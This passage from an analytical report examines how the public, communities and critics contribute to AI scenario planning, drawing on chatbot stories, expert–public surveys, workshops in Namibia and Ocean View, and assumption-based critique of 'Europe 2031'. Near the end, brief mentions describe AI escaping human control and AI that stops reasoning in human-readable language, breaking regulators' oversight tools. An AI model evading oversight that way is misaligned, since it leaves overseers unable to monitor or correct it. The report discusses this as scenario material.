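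The remaining 106 writers were more mixed than the Europeans. Fifty-one were white, 20 Black, 14 Asian or Pacific Islander and 11 Hispanic, and 59 had at least a bachelor's degree. Their stories described these effects, and some stories described more than one kind:

| Effects of chatbots | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
| Undesirable | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

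For individuals, the writers expected about as much good as harm. Chatbots helped characters lose weight, balance work and family, or talk to their teenagers, and kept people with depression company. In other stories, characters lost the habit of thinking for themselves, withdrew from their friends or lost their jobs. For society, harmful effects outnumbered good ones by five to one. The harms included unemployment, more misinformation and power concentrated in a few companies. In the few hopeful stories, chatbots brought communities together or made languages easier to learn.

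This pattern could itself make an interesting scenario, in which everybody adopts chatbots because they help and the result is a society that hardly anybody wanted. The writers did not set out to make that argument, which appears only when their stories are read together. A survey that asked only for harms would not have revealed it.

The briefing seems to have affected these stories too. Its sample requests included scheduling an appointment, and scheduling was among the most common uses in the 51 stories set in everyday private life. People may well expect to use chatbots that way, but the briefing had just suggested it.

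Kieslich and colleagues also looked for differences between writers. White participants described undesirable effects in 59% of their stories, compared with 44% for other participants. This was the only statistically significant link among the 18 they tested, and one in twenty such tests will look significant by chance. The statistical model as a whole explained too little to be reliable, and the team calls the result exploratory.

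### How far the stories go beyond expert lists

According to the chatbot team, ordinary users raised issues that expert assessments leave out, above all what should remain human. Some asked which skills people will still need, whether creativity means anything if a machine can imitate it, and what happens to human connection when nobody can tell a person's words from an AI's. One feared that people would abandon religion. Another expected birth rates to fall as users became more isolated.

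Expert lists cover many of the other themes. The news study describes one, a literature review by Weidinger and colleagues that identified 21 risks of language models. Its categories include discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, manipulation of users and harms from automation, which cover the fake news, breaches of privacy and job losses in the chatbot stories. The chatbot team did not match its themes against such a list, so it's hard to say how many were new. Lists of risks leave out benefits by definition, so finding benefits in the stories doesn't show that experts overlooked them.

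An expert list might include over-reliance as a single entry, but the stories add some context. In them, a person loses their job after submitting poor work that a chatbot wrote, or an honest applicant competes with people whose chatbots wrote their applications. Most writers worried less about chatbots malfunctioning than about what happens when chatbots work well and everybody depends on them. A team that starts from a list of technical failures could easily miss harms that arise this way.

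Kieslich and colleagues argue for paying attention to rare answers, which they call the long tail. For example, they propose asking religious groups about AI's effect on faith and patients about its effect on mental health. A scenario team should probably do the same, because a cause that one writer in a hundred mentions can still lead to a very different future.

### Larger samples outside Europe and the United States

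Studies with bigger and more international samples mostly ask for opinions rather than stories. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in AI, runs surveys called Global Dialogues every other month. Participants answer questions about a current topic through an AI-assisted interface that also collects the reasons for their views. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. However, the organisers choose the topics, and each round averages about a dozen people per country, too few to represent any one country.

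The next round came closer to asking people to describe a future. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the views of 1,041 people in 64 countries on the economic future they wanted from AI. In scenario terminology, this is a normative question. The answers could supply the goals for a set of scenarios, but not the events leading to them.

Zarinah Agnew, the same organisation's research director, reports that nearly one in five people worldwide consider a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, and that more than one in ten would consider one themselves if AI became advanced enough. In the chatbot stories, some of the American writers imagined artificial companions, while others feared isolation. A set of scenarios that treated such relationships only as harmful would leave out the view of a sizeable minority.

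Expectations differ considerably between countries. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), part of its yearly AI Index, more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore say that AI will profoundly change their lives within three to five years. Stanford HAI counts these countries among the most optimistic, although people who expect profound change may dislike it. A survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, published in 2021, found mostly worry and futuristic expectations in richer countries and more enthusiasm in poorer ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, reports that Japanese respondents opposed using AI to raise children or care for people.

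National averages don't show whether people imagine different events or only feel differently about the same ones. To find out, researchers would have to ask people with different outlooks, such as hopeful Malaysians and worried Germans, to write scenarios.

### The same questions for experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI researchers about the same 71 short statements, such as "AI creates many jobs". Each person rated 15 of them, picked at random, on how likely the development was within ten years, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad overall. These are the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100:

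| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The researchers expected more to happen than the public did and worried less about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey found a gap in the same direction, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reports that the latest AI Index describes a growing one. Even so, the researchers and the public largely agreed on which developments were more likely than others, with a correlation of 0.73. The public gave higher odds than the researchers to AI destroying humanity, causing loneliness and escaping human control. The researchers gave higher odds to AI improving health, favouring certain groups of people and becoming humorous.

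These differences on single statements are unreliable. With 15 ratings per person, each statement had about 232 ratings from the public but only about 25 from researchers, and individual ratings varied widely. The researchers' average for any one statement could easily be off by 13 points or more. Brauner and colleagues took the wider spread of the researchers' averages as a sign of a more nuanced view, but averages of 25 ratings vary more than averages of 232 anyway. The groups also differed in age and sex, which may explain some of the differences that look like effects of expertise. The researchers had a median age of 36.5 and were mostly men, while the public sample had a median age of 51 and slightly more women than men.

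Researchers had drawn up all 71 statements from expert workshops and earlier work, and the public could rate these futures but not add others. The survey therefore measures how far lay people share the experts' expectations about the experts' own topics, which makes the agreement on likelihoods less reassuring for scenario writers.

For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans, representative in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, to write their fears and hopes about AI in their own words on an interactive website. The researchers compared these answers with the views of the 100 people whom *Time* magazine named the most influential in AI in 2023. They found that the public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influential people saw many benefits and spoke more about regulation.

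The comparison is uneven because the influential people never answered the question. The team extracted their hopes and fears from published interviews in which *Time*'s reporters had asked them about their achievements. A chief executive talking to a magazine about her company will probably mention regulation more often than someone filling in a blank box marked "fears".

They also found that women and people of colour on *Time*'s list often held different views from women and people of colour among the public. Inviting a more varied group of prominent people onto a panel may therefore not bring in the views its organisers hoped for.

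The study that comes closest to a fair comparison of what people raise unprompted is a small one from 2024 by Jensen and colleagues, summarised by Brauner and colleagues. It interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups said that AI reflects its makers' values and biases, and both supported human oversight. Neither this study nor the two larger ones asked for a causal story. Experts do write at length when asked, as they did for Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which collected written answers about AI and human resilience from a nonrandom group of experts. Giving experts and the public the same brief, with the same choice of characters, would cost little compared with most exercises in the field.

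### Films, headlines and daily life

One objection is that people who don't work on AI get their ideas about it from films and headlines, so asking more of them produces more copies of the same few plots. The evidence partly supports this. A brave investigative reporter who fights misinformation, seemingly a character from the cinema, appeared repeatedly in the news stories. The impacts that all three groups raised were mostly those covered in newspapers. The public's relatively high odds for AI destroying humanity also fit the objection, as does the lack of attention to energy and water, which few people discussed in 2023.

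But films and headlines can't fully explain the public's worry about AI, since practitioners read the same headlines. Research reviewed by Brauner and colleagues suggests that the public may have first picked up the fear of human extinction from experts. Three decades of AI coverage in the *New York Times* were more positive than negative, although a study of headlines found a darker tone after ChatGPT appeared. Another study found that people with more education and more knowledge about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, which is hard to explain if worry comes from ignorance.

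Defenders of lay scenarios reply that ordinary people know how systems are used in daily life. The chatbot stories describe many such uses, including some a developer might not think of, like a parent asking how to talk to a teenager. The person who made the remark about cigarette packets had noticed what people do with warnings. But knowledge of daily life in 2023 is of limited help in imagining 2028, and some of the everyday details came from the briefing.

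The chatbot study contains a rough test of both claims. The team asked participants how often they read or watched news about AI and how often they used chatbots. If the stories mainly repeated the news, people who followed it closely should have written different stories from people who rarely saw any. If personal experience mattered most, regular chatbot users should have written different stories from people who had never tried one. Neither habit predicted whether a story described good or bad effects. But a sample of 106 can miss a moderate link, and "good or bad" is a crude description of a story, so the result mostly shows that neither claim is proven.

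The objection applies more to the stories' themes than to their details. Lay writers add little when they report that AI will eliminate jobs and spread lies, because any panel would have listed both. They add more when they describe who ignores a label and why. Coding keeps the themes and discards most of the details, so a scenario team would do better to read the stories than to rely on the published tables. At 300 words each, the stories take about a day to read.

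Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge in both studies that online panels such as Prolific miss some of the people AI may affect most, including those with few digital skills. They recommend meeting these groups in person, with help from non-profit organisations.

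## Workshops with communities left out of technology planning

In the story-writing surveys, the researchers chose the subject, the length and the five-year horizon, and they kept the stories. Participants in an in-person community workshop can choose the subject, respond with a dance or a walk through the village instead of a text, and sometimes control what happens to the result. *Dream the Dream* (2026), for example, describes workshops on how LGBTQ+ and cisgender people could communicate in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). The organisers began by asking what was missing from the technology agenda.

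The workshops below come from computing researchers, who usually call the method speculative design. Participants invent objects or stories from a possible future to question the present. An invented object isn't yet a scenario, because it lacks an account of how its future came about. Organisers also vary greatly in how much freedom they give participants.

### Four levels of participation

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, drew on nine traditions, from product design to political theory, to distinguish four levels of participation. Suppose the welfare agency with the claim-scoring system wants claimants to help with its scenarios:

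- Consult: the organisers ask for preferences. The agency shows claimants four finished scenarios and asks which worries them most.
- Include: participants discuss options that the organisers have drawn up. The agency drafts the scenarios, claimants object to parts of them, and the agency rewrites those parts.
- Collaborate: participants help to create the options. Claimants and officials write scenarios together, and the agency decides which to publish.
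- Own: participants shape the process and decide on the outcome. An association of claimants sets the question and decides whether the agency sees the answer. It might ask how people who can't work will live in 2036, and the scoring system might barely come up.

Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership. They used the levels to examine 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems, and found that most projects only consulted people. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values through methods such as interviews and role-play, 57 did so only once.

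None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because Delgado and colleagues looked for papers describing AI systems being designed, and a group that decided against AI would rarely have led to such a paper. But their interviews with 12 of the researchers also suggest that participants could often discuss only how an organisation would deploy AI, not whether it should.

### Who writes the scenarios

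*Scenarios in Computing Research*, the review that found how seldom non-experts write scenarios, applies the same four levels to 59 papers published between January 2015 and January 2025. This is who wrote the scenarios in the 56 that involved participants:

| Level | Papers | Experts alone | Experts and non-experts | Non-experts alone | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | 21 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
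| Include | 13 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Collaborate | 17 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Own | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The review defines inclusion slightly more strictly than Delgado and colleagues, who count a discussion of ready-made options as inclusion. The reviewers call this consultation unless participants can change the options. The bottom row is also less informative than it looks, because a study in which experts wrote everything could hardly meet the definition of ownership.

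Among the 17 papers at the collaborate level, experts alone wrote the scenarios in five. In such cases, researchers may listen to a workshop and then write the stories themselves. Across all 59 papers in the review, researchers wrote scenarios from their observations of a community in 19. A study can therefore score well on participation even if participants wrote none of its text.

Twelve of the 59 papers aimed to empower marginalised groups. Five of these concerned Black people and other people of colour, four concerned people with disabilities or chronic illnesses, two concerned Indigenous communities, and one concerned Iraqi refugees in Australia. Only one of the twelve was about AI, a study with working-class residents of Detroit that the reviewers placed at the "own" level. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers, and at that rate it would have been the subject of about four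 of the twelve. Five of the twelve dealt with emerging technology in general, which may include AI. The review covers only full-length papers in English from one digital library, so it leaves out anything that community organisations published themselves.

The four disability studies gave participants less control than their aim suggests. In two of them, one with blind and low-vision people and one with autistic people who stream on Twitch, experts alone wrote the scenarios and only consulted participants. The reviewers list experts and non-experts as joint writers of the other two, but they also record no participation in one of these, which is hard to reconcile. The reviewers' categories may also hide some disabled writers, since a disabled researcher counts as an expert.

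These studies show how much the workshop format can vary. All four used something besides text, and the one with blind and low-vision people used only speech. In one of the Indigenous studies, researchers working with the Imazighen of Morocco used wordless storyboards so that people who couldn't read could take part.

### A walk with ovaHimba elders

The reviewers also gave the "own" rating to a study with the ovaHimba, a semi-nomadic people in Namibia and Angola who herd cattle and goats. *Ancestral and Cultural Futuring* (Muashekele, Winschiers-Theophilus and colleagues, 2023) describes four sessions over three days in two Namibian villages, Otjisa and Epupa. The team had worked with local people for years and included a village elder and a Himba computer science graduate. But the subject came from a wider project on green energy. Earlier sessions had produced ordinary uses for it, such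 as lighting and charging, and the researchers now wanted unusual ones.

The first session, with 14 people in Otjisa, was about the concept of the future. Their language has no exact word for it, and they settled on *kombunda*, which means either something behind you or something you will do later. The future is behind because nobody can see it, and the present is in front. Participants said that they read the intestines of slaughtered animals for signs of rain or death. They prepare for what the signs foretell, with the help of their ancestors, rather than trying to prevent it. In this respect their practice is closer to an explorative scenario, which prepares people for events outside their control, than to a normative one.

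Three elders then led an hour's walk. One participant remembered when Otjisa was full of wildlife and big trees and people produced honey, and he proposed a future built around these things. Participants also suggested a lodge for tourists. The researchers saw potential in the lodge but explained that they wanted ideas about green energy and emerging technology. When participants offered none, the researchers proposed their own, including artificial clouds that bring rain and a drone that hunts and looks after livestock. Participants liked the clouds but reacted to the drone with disbelief, and one man asked why the team had given up its usual way of designing things together.

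In Epupa, where 16 people took part, participants raised a more basic objection to the herding drone. One asked "how can goat that is herded by a robot be considered Himba goat". An elder argued that children should herd the goats because that is how they learn the community's practices. She didn't oppose machines in general, and asked the researchers to bring the rain machine immediately. Younger participants thought the old and the modern could be combined, and one of them described this as keeping a small taste of the old to please the elders.

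Muashekele and colleagues report that their prompts led to no speculative ideas, and partly blame the villagers' limited exposure to technology. They found that the villagers instead showed agency in deciding which technologies to let in and which tasks to keep for people.

The first conclusion seems too harsh on the participants. A future where the wildlife returns is very different from the present, and the discussion also covered what had driven the animals away, including lack of rain, deforestation and government interventions. That future didn't count because it contained no new device. The self-rating, though, seems too generous. The villagers decided what they thought of the prompts, but the researchers chose the subject, supplied most of the inventions and turned the conversation back when it strayed.

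### Afrofuturist cards and stories

The silences in Otjisa show how hard it is to ask people for wild ideas about an unfamiliar technology. Afrofuturist methods instead start from a tradition of imagining that the participants already share. Afrofuturism envisions futures from a Black point of view, often through science fiction. The film *Black Panther*, for instance, explores what would have happened if nobody had colonised Africa.

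Two American design researchers, Kirsten Bray and Christina Harrington, turned this tradition into a workshop tool. *Eff the ineffable* (2022) describes how they used cards to help Black and brown communities speculate about the future, hoping to move away from the designer as the expert. The review by Barnett's team places their 2021 study at the collaborate level and lists non-experts as the writers.

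Bray, Harrington and three colleagues published a fuller toolkit in 2022. According to a reader's notes on it, *Afrofuturist Design Toolkit-Bray*, community design experts led four online meetings, working with a draft of the toolkit and an earlier workbook. The team then held 27 interviews to learn how designers would use the toolkit. Each meeting had its own focus, but the reader couldn't tell whether the team had planned that focus or it had emerged in the discussion, so it is unclear who set the topics. As described in the notes, the interviews can show whether designers find the toolkit useful, but not whether communities imagine different futures with it than without it.

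*What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026) describes a weekend programme that brings the same tradition to storytelling with AI. It encouraged Black girls to write counter-stories, which retell traditional characters' stories from another side. Changing the main character can change a scenario too, though the writer still has to work out the consequences.

### Ocean View reimagines AI

The most detailed recent case about AI comes from Ocean View, a poor township on the edge of Cape Town. The apartheid government set it up in 1968 for people it had forced out of nearby areas. *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops there between October 2024 and February 2025, each lasting six to seven hours. Two leaders of Art Vibrations, a local youth organisation, helped plan and run the workshops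 and co-wrote the paper.

Local artists opened the workshops. Before the first one, the organisers asked them what AI meant to them and deliberately told them nothing about how it works. They responded with a robotic dance, a rap made with AI and a painting. Participants then tried out chatbots and other AI tools and saw an AI-managed hydroponic system, which grows plants without soil. In the second workshop, groups interested in education, farming and community life each developed an idea. In the third, they designed AI for Ocean View as a whole.

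Many of their designs dealt with obstacles that better-off users rarely face. The education group invented StreetWise, an offline voice application that speaks Afrikaaps, the local language, and prints a study plan or instructions for applying for a job. The group also wanted online schooling, because many pupils leave the only local high school to earn money for their families. Another group designed a home with a fingerprint scanner that warns the household when someone tries to get in. The farming group wanted to clean dishwater and use it on crops. AlvinBot, from the third workshop, would offer free information offline and help people write CVs.

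The discussions in the first workshop went further than the designs. Several older people worried that young people would stop coming to them for advice if AI became wiser than they were. Musicians feared imitation by AI, while a dancer saw little threat because people invent new moves every day. One participant asked whether to spend "R50 towards the robot or R50 towards bread".

The question about bread could have led to a future in which Ocean View did without AI and spent the money on something else, but the later prompts made that unlikely. The farming group had to imagine a farm that used AI, and participants in the third workshop had to consider what would happen if they designed an AI system to solve local problems. As in the 80 papers that Delgado and colleagues studied, people could shape the AI but had no obvious opportunity to reject it.

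### What a scenario team could use

These workshops produced different goals for technology, conditions for accepting it and, in Epupa, a refusal. None of them asked participants for driving forces or critical uncertainties, so the last column of this table is an inference from what they said:

| Place | What the organisers wanted | What participants offered | A possible uncertainty for a scenario |
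|---|---|---|---|
| Otjisa | Unusual uses of green energy | A return of wildlife and honey; a tourist lodge | Whether investment restores the land or brings in new machines |
| Epupa | Ways to combine technology and culture | Yes to a rain machine, no to a herding drone | Which tasks a community reserves for people |
| Ocean View | AI designs for local problems | Free, offline services in Afrikaaps | Who pays for access, and which languages AI speaks well |

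The older people's worry in Ocean View could easily become a scenario in which, as in many of the chatbot stories, the harm comes from a system that works as intended. A free assistant that speaks good Afrikaaps arrives in 2028, and people use it to look up pension dates and directions to the clinic. It answers patiently at any hour, so teenagers start asking it about quarrels and money as well. By 2034 few of them go to an older neighbour for advice, and the disputes those neighbours used to settle end up with the police.

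No published AI scenario set appears to have used results like these. The published accounts of AI 2027, the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios and AI Pathways credit specialists and reviewers, and none mentions a community workshop. One likely reason is that a scenario team looking for causes and dates will find a workshop's drawing of a water filter hard to use. Scale is probably another, since the scenario sets follow governments and leading AI companies, while a workshop may cover a single township. One way to connect workshops and scenario sets would be to adapt Avin and colleagues' role-play, as they suggested.

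### Token sessions, unpaid work and speaking for others

Participation scholars call a process pseudo-participation when people only choose between or rate ready-made options. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often means two hours, and argued that this is better than nothing. Others described pressure from company targets, short grants and the need to publish quickly. Two hours can help a scenario team, because a single remark may reveal a cause that nobody on the team had thought of. But the team does harm if it then presents its scenarios as the community's own. Stating the level of participation and who wrote the text would prevent most of that harm.

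Workshops also take a lot of participants' time. In Ocean View, each participant received 200 rand in airtime for trying out AI tools and 300 rand (about $18) for taking part. If the 300 rand covered all three days, as the wording suggests, it came to a dollar an hour or less. Attendance fell from 24 to 18 and then to 12. The organisers had accepted only people who were free on all three dates, but later moved the last workshop from the end of 2024 to February, which may explain some of the drop. Those who stayed probably had more free time than those who left, so low pay can also affect whose ideas about the future the organisers hear.

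Proper wages and a share of the credit would help. Two community leaders in Ocean View became co-authors, though the other participants appear only as numbers. Some of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed preferred lighter methods, such as follow-up surveys, for people who don't want to attend several sessions. These methods save participants' time but return control of the questions to the organisers.

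Another objection is that a small group ends up speaking for many people. Ocean View has an estimated population of about 40,000, and the 24 participants came through organisations that already knew them. One researcher in Delgado and colleagues' study admitted starting with people who were easy to contact and leaving out those the project was meant to help. Even people within a small group disagree, as the older and younger people in Epupa did. A report that "the ovaHimba reject herding drones" would hide that people in Otjisa mostly doubted the drone could exist.

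Organisers can reduce this problem by not asking for agreement. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop whose organisers avoided seeking consensus because it tends to suppress minority views and conflicting interests. This suits scenario work, where a disagreement between generations may itself be a critical uncertainty. A team can write a future in which a village's opponents of a drone win without knowing what share of the village opposes it, though the team would need to know that share before claiming that such a future is likely.

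Finally, the results are hard to compare. One group produces a dance and another a home security system, and researchers can't count themes across them as they do with 300-word stories. Asking every group to fill in the same form would solve this, but it could repeat what happened in Otjisa, where the organisers' idea of a proper answer pushed aside the honey and the lodge. *In search of alternative futures*, which describes a game that researchers designed with a San community in southern Africa, similarly argues that mainstream methods steer people towards a narrow set of futures.

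A compromise would be to let each group finish in its own way, then ask everyone the same two questions: what would have to happen first, and who would try to stop it? The answers would give a scenario team causes to compare, whether they came from a dance, a walk or a story. In Otjisa, participants partly answered the first question before anyone asked it, when they explained why the wildlife had gone.

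## Challenging the assumptions behind a scenario

When the villagers in Epupa refused the herding drone, they exposed the researchers' assumption that herding was a chore a machine could take over. Most scenario teams never meet anyone who objects like that, so planners and researchers have developed procedures that make teams look for their own assumptions and challenge them. A 2026 scenario about Europe's dependence on foreign AI is a good test case because one critic has already publicly challenged some of its assumptions.

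### Europe 2031 and its critic

In *Europe 2031*, Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues (2026) tell a five-year story about Europe's slide into irrelevance. They are a small group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, and they name *AI 2027* as a major inspiration. They don't mean their story as a prediction, but they want readers to find it plausible enough to take very seriously.

In the story, criminals use an openly released model for a wave of ransomware in 2027, and the United States and China respond by banning open versions of the most capable models. In 2029 computing power runs short. Washington rations access to the best AI by country, and most of Europe's allocation from American cloud companies is halved. European growth falls behind, and an American AI company buys distressed carmakers for their floor space and data. In 2031 the White House demands control of ASML,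 the Dutch company whose machines the whole chip industry needs. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China or decline in isolation.

The story comes with a plan for Europe to build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity, partly with American companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. Under the plan, Europe would also form a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, make its labour markets more flexible, build on its strength in robotics and offer voters a positive vision of AI.

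Frederike Kaltheuner, who writes about European technology policy, accepts that Europe has reacted too slowly. But in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* (2026), she objects that the scenario dramatises the consequences of ignoring a real danger and leaves out those of acting on a false one. She says the plan's target of 15% of the world's AI computing capacity would mean 55 gigawatts on European soil by 2031, against about 2 today. That capacity, running continuously, would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024.

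Her account is harsher than the text in places. She describes the labour proposal as weakening protections, whereas *Europe 2031* recommends the Danish model, which makes it easier for firms to change and gives displaced workers retraining and income support. But this doesn't affect her main point, which is that the plan needs several uncertain things to be true at once, and the story only shows a world in which they are.

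### How assumption-based planning works

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, whose long-range planners had been extrapolating trends as far as thirty years ahead. The method starts from a finished plan, a time horizon and people who know the plan well. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, and set out five steps:

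1. List the assumptions, and keep those whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, his book on the method, calls these "load-bearing".
2. Find out which of them could plausibly fail before the horizon, and in what ways.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption weakening.
4. Plan shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true (or to bring it down, if its failure would be welcome).
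5. Plan hedging actions. The team imagines a world where the assumption has already failed and asks what it could do today to prepare.

Dewar illustrates the method with a dinner date on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, booking the table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedge. The assumption most likely to ruin the evening is one the planner didn't realize they were making, such as that the guest eats seafood.

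Plans rarely state such assumptions, so the team has to infer them. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for sentences that express a choice. For example, "We will stress offensive operations" implies a belief about future battlefields, while "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" implies almost nothing, because no army would plan to produce bad ones. The recommendation in *Europe 2031* to offer a positive vision of AI also implies almost nothing. But its advice to seek guaranteed access to American models, on the grounds that Europe probably can't compete in language models any more, depends on beliefs about technology, prices and American politics.

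For the Army, the RAND team found 23 assumptions behind a draft plan, 15 stated and eight unstated. To find out what could make them fail, it asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. People ask only about things they think might have changed, so the questions showed which changes the experts thought possible. The experts also had no news from those thirty years to extrapolate from. Fourteen of them finished the exercise. The team turned four of the threatened assumptions into fictional worlds, including one where the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman.

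The list of assumptions can grow too long, and a team that cuts it early may drop the one that matters. Some assumptions are too awkward to discuss, such as the one in the Army's plan that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. Signposts can also be ambiguous. The United Nations could step into three out of four conflicts and still not have taken over America's role. Specific signposts work better. In the 1980s Shell worried that a reforming Soviet Union would sell cheap gas to Europe, so its planners picked out possible reformers to watch, including Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist whom he brought to Moscow in 1985 as his chief economic adviser.

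There is little evidence that the method prevents surprises, as its developers admit. Dewar mentions a manufacturing company whose plans assumed that the economic boom would continue. His team pointed this out in late 2000, but the market turned before the company had fully thought through a downturn. Dewar writes that the company was "not entirely surprised", though also not entirely prepared. Dewar and colleagues argue that the practical test is whether planners find the method useful. This test is weak because planners may find an exercise useful and still be surprised.

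### Five assumptions of Europe 2031, reversed

Some of the assumptions below belong to the story and others to the plan. The table mostly follows Kaltheuner's essay, although her list of five premises differs slightly and also includes the profitability of the leading AI companies and Europe's chances in robotics.

| Assumption | What depends on it | A sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes whole economies within years | Europe's growth falls far behind America's | Firms with the best AI grow no faster than their competitors |
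| The leading models stay well ahead | Countries without them lose out | Other models keep catching up within months |
| Washington and Beijing both ban open models | Europe has no substitute for closed American models | Chinese companies go on publishing strong models |
| Users gain more from AI than its suppliers take | Access is worth large concessions | Price rises swallow the savings |
| A guarantee of access holds in a shortage | The new data centres make Europe safer | Washington breaks smaller promises about chips or models |

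Reversing one assumption at a time, and supplying causes, gives five other scenarios:

- The slow rollout. By 2028 AI can do most office work, but insurers won't cover it unsupervised and courts take years to settle who pays for its mistakes. American growth barely rises. Europe's new data centres stand half idle, and their owners hold governments to the purchase contracts they signed in the rush of 2027.
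- Interchangeable models. Six companies sell models that customers can't tell apart, so prices fall to the cost of running them. The money goes to chip makers and cloud companies. ASML earns more than ever, and Europe's governments quarrel over how much of its profit the Netherlands should share.
- Open models survive. Beijing refuses a ban because free models spread Chinese technology. European hospitals adapt them and run them on their own machines. The criminals have them too, so the ransomware never stops, and every hospital board has to decide whether it trusts the software.
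- The locked-in customer. Europe gets all the access it asked for. Its firms rebuild their work around two American systems, and after a few years they can't leave. Prices rise until they take most of the savings, while workers still lose their jobs.
- The broken guarantee. Europe builds the capacity and signs its agreement. Two years later demand outruns supply and Washington serves its own customers first. The data centres in Europe keep running, with last year's models.

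The last of these is hardly a reversal, since the original story points the same way. Kaltheuner observes that its American government imposes rationing as a routine decision in a shortage, and that a legal guarantee could hardly prevent this. So the scenario's story undermines its own plan. A team can find this kind of mistake by listing the assumptions of its story and those of its recommendations together.

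Kaltheuner's own proposals can fill the remaining steps. Governments and other large buyers could insist on being able to switch suppliers, which would make lock-in less likely (a shaping action). Europe could train smaller models or adapt open ones, so that it has models to use if access fails (a hedge).

*What if ... not?*, a volume from the EU's foreign policy think tank, EUISS, collects such reversals, with chapters on an Africa that does not integrate, a mass migration that does not happen and a United States that cannot guarantee the EU's security. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* calls the scenario it responds to "a bit arbitrary" because other stories would seem just as good. The ease of writing alternatives supports that complaint.

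Reversal is limited, though, because the opposite of an assumption is still about the same subject. All five new scenarios therefore concern access, prices and governments. Reversing assumptions would not lead from this list to the fear among older people in Ocean View that the young would stop asking them for advice.

The list also lacks an assumption that everybody in this debate seems to share, that the AI systems of 2031 will do what their owners want. In the story, AI stops reasoning in human-readable language in 2028, which breaks the regulators' oversight tools. The later crises in the website's summary come from trade rules, takeovers and debt. Juijn and colleagues say elsewhere on the site that they see a serious chance of advanced AI going badly wrong, and that they deliberately kept to sovereignty. That is a fair choice, but if the owners lost control of their systems, Europe's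 bargaining for access would matter very little.

### The odds that all five hold

Suppose a reader thinks that each of the five assumptions has an 80% chance of being true. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For that chance to reach 80%, each assumption would have to be about 96% certain. The 80% is only an illustration, and Kaltheuner gives no probabilities.

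These assumptions are probably not independent, because one development could settle several of them at once. If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, the leaders will probably pull away, economies will change faster and users will gain more. If progress levels off, those assumptions will probably all fail. Dewar and colleagues noticed that a single signpost can also bear on several assumptions. In 1985, signs that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have cast doubt on assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and the future of NATO.

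The effect can be large. Suppose rapid self-improvement has a 70% chance of happening, and each of the five assumptions is 95% likely to hold if it happens and 45% likely if it doesn't. Each assumption still has an overall chance of 80%, since 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8. If nothing else connects the assumptions, the chance that all five hold is 0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵, or about 55%.

Some assumptions make others less likely. For example, the second makes the fifth less likely, because the further ahead the leading American models are, the more Washington gains by keeping them to itself. If we know only that each assumption is 80% likely, the probability that all of them hold could be anything from zero to 80%.

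A low probability doesn't discredit the scenario, because any detailed scenario is improbable, but it matters for a plan that works only if the whole chain holds. Retraining displaced workers and screening foreign bids for European manufacturers would be sensible in most of the reversed scenarios. Building 55 gigawatts of capacity to run American models makes sense only if nearly all of the chain holds.

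### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Kaltheuner describes closed-door meetings on *Europe 2031* where a consensus seemed to have formed. After nearly every one, she writes, someone quietly handed her a card and said they would like to understand her doubts better. This is one person's anecdote, but it is consistent with junior staff's reluctance to speak up in scenario workshops.

Wright and colleagues describe two techniques that assign people to raise objections, drawing on work by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986). In devil's advocacy, one sub-group presents a proposal and another criticises it, without having to offer a better one. In dialectical inquiry, each sub-group works out its own strategy, and then everyone debates the assumptions behind them. To make sure the strategies differ, the organisers can have the second sub-group start from the opposite of the first one's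 assumptions.

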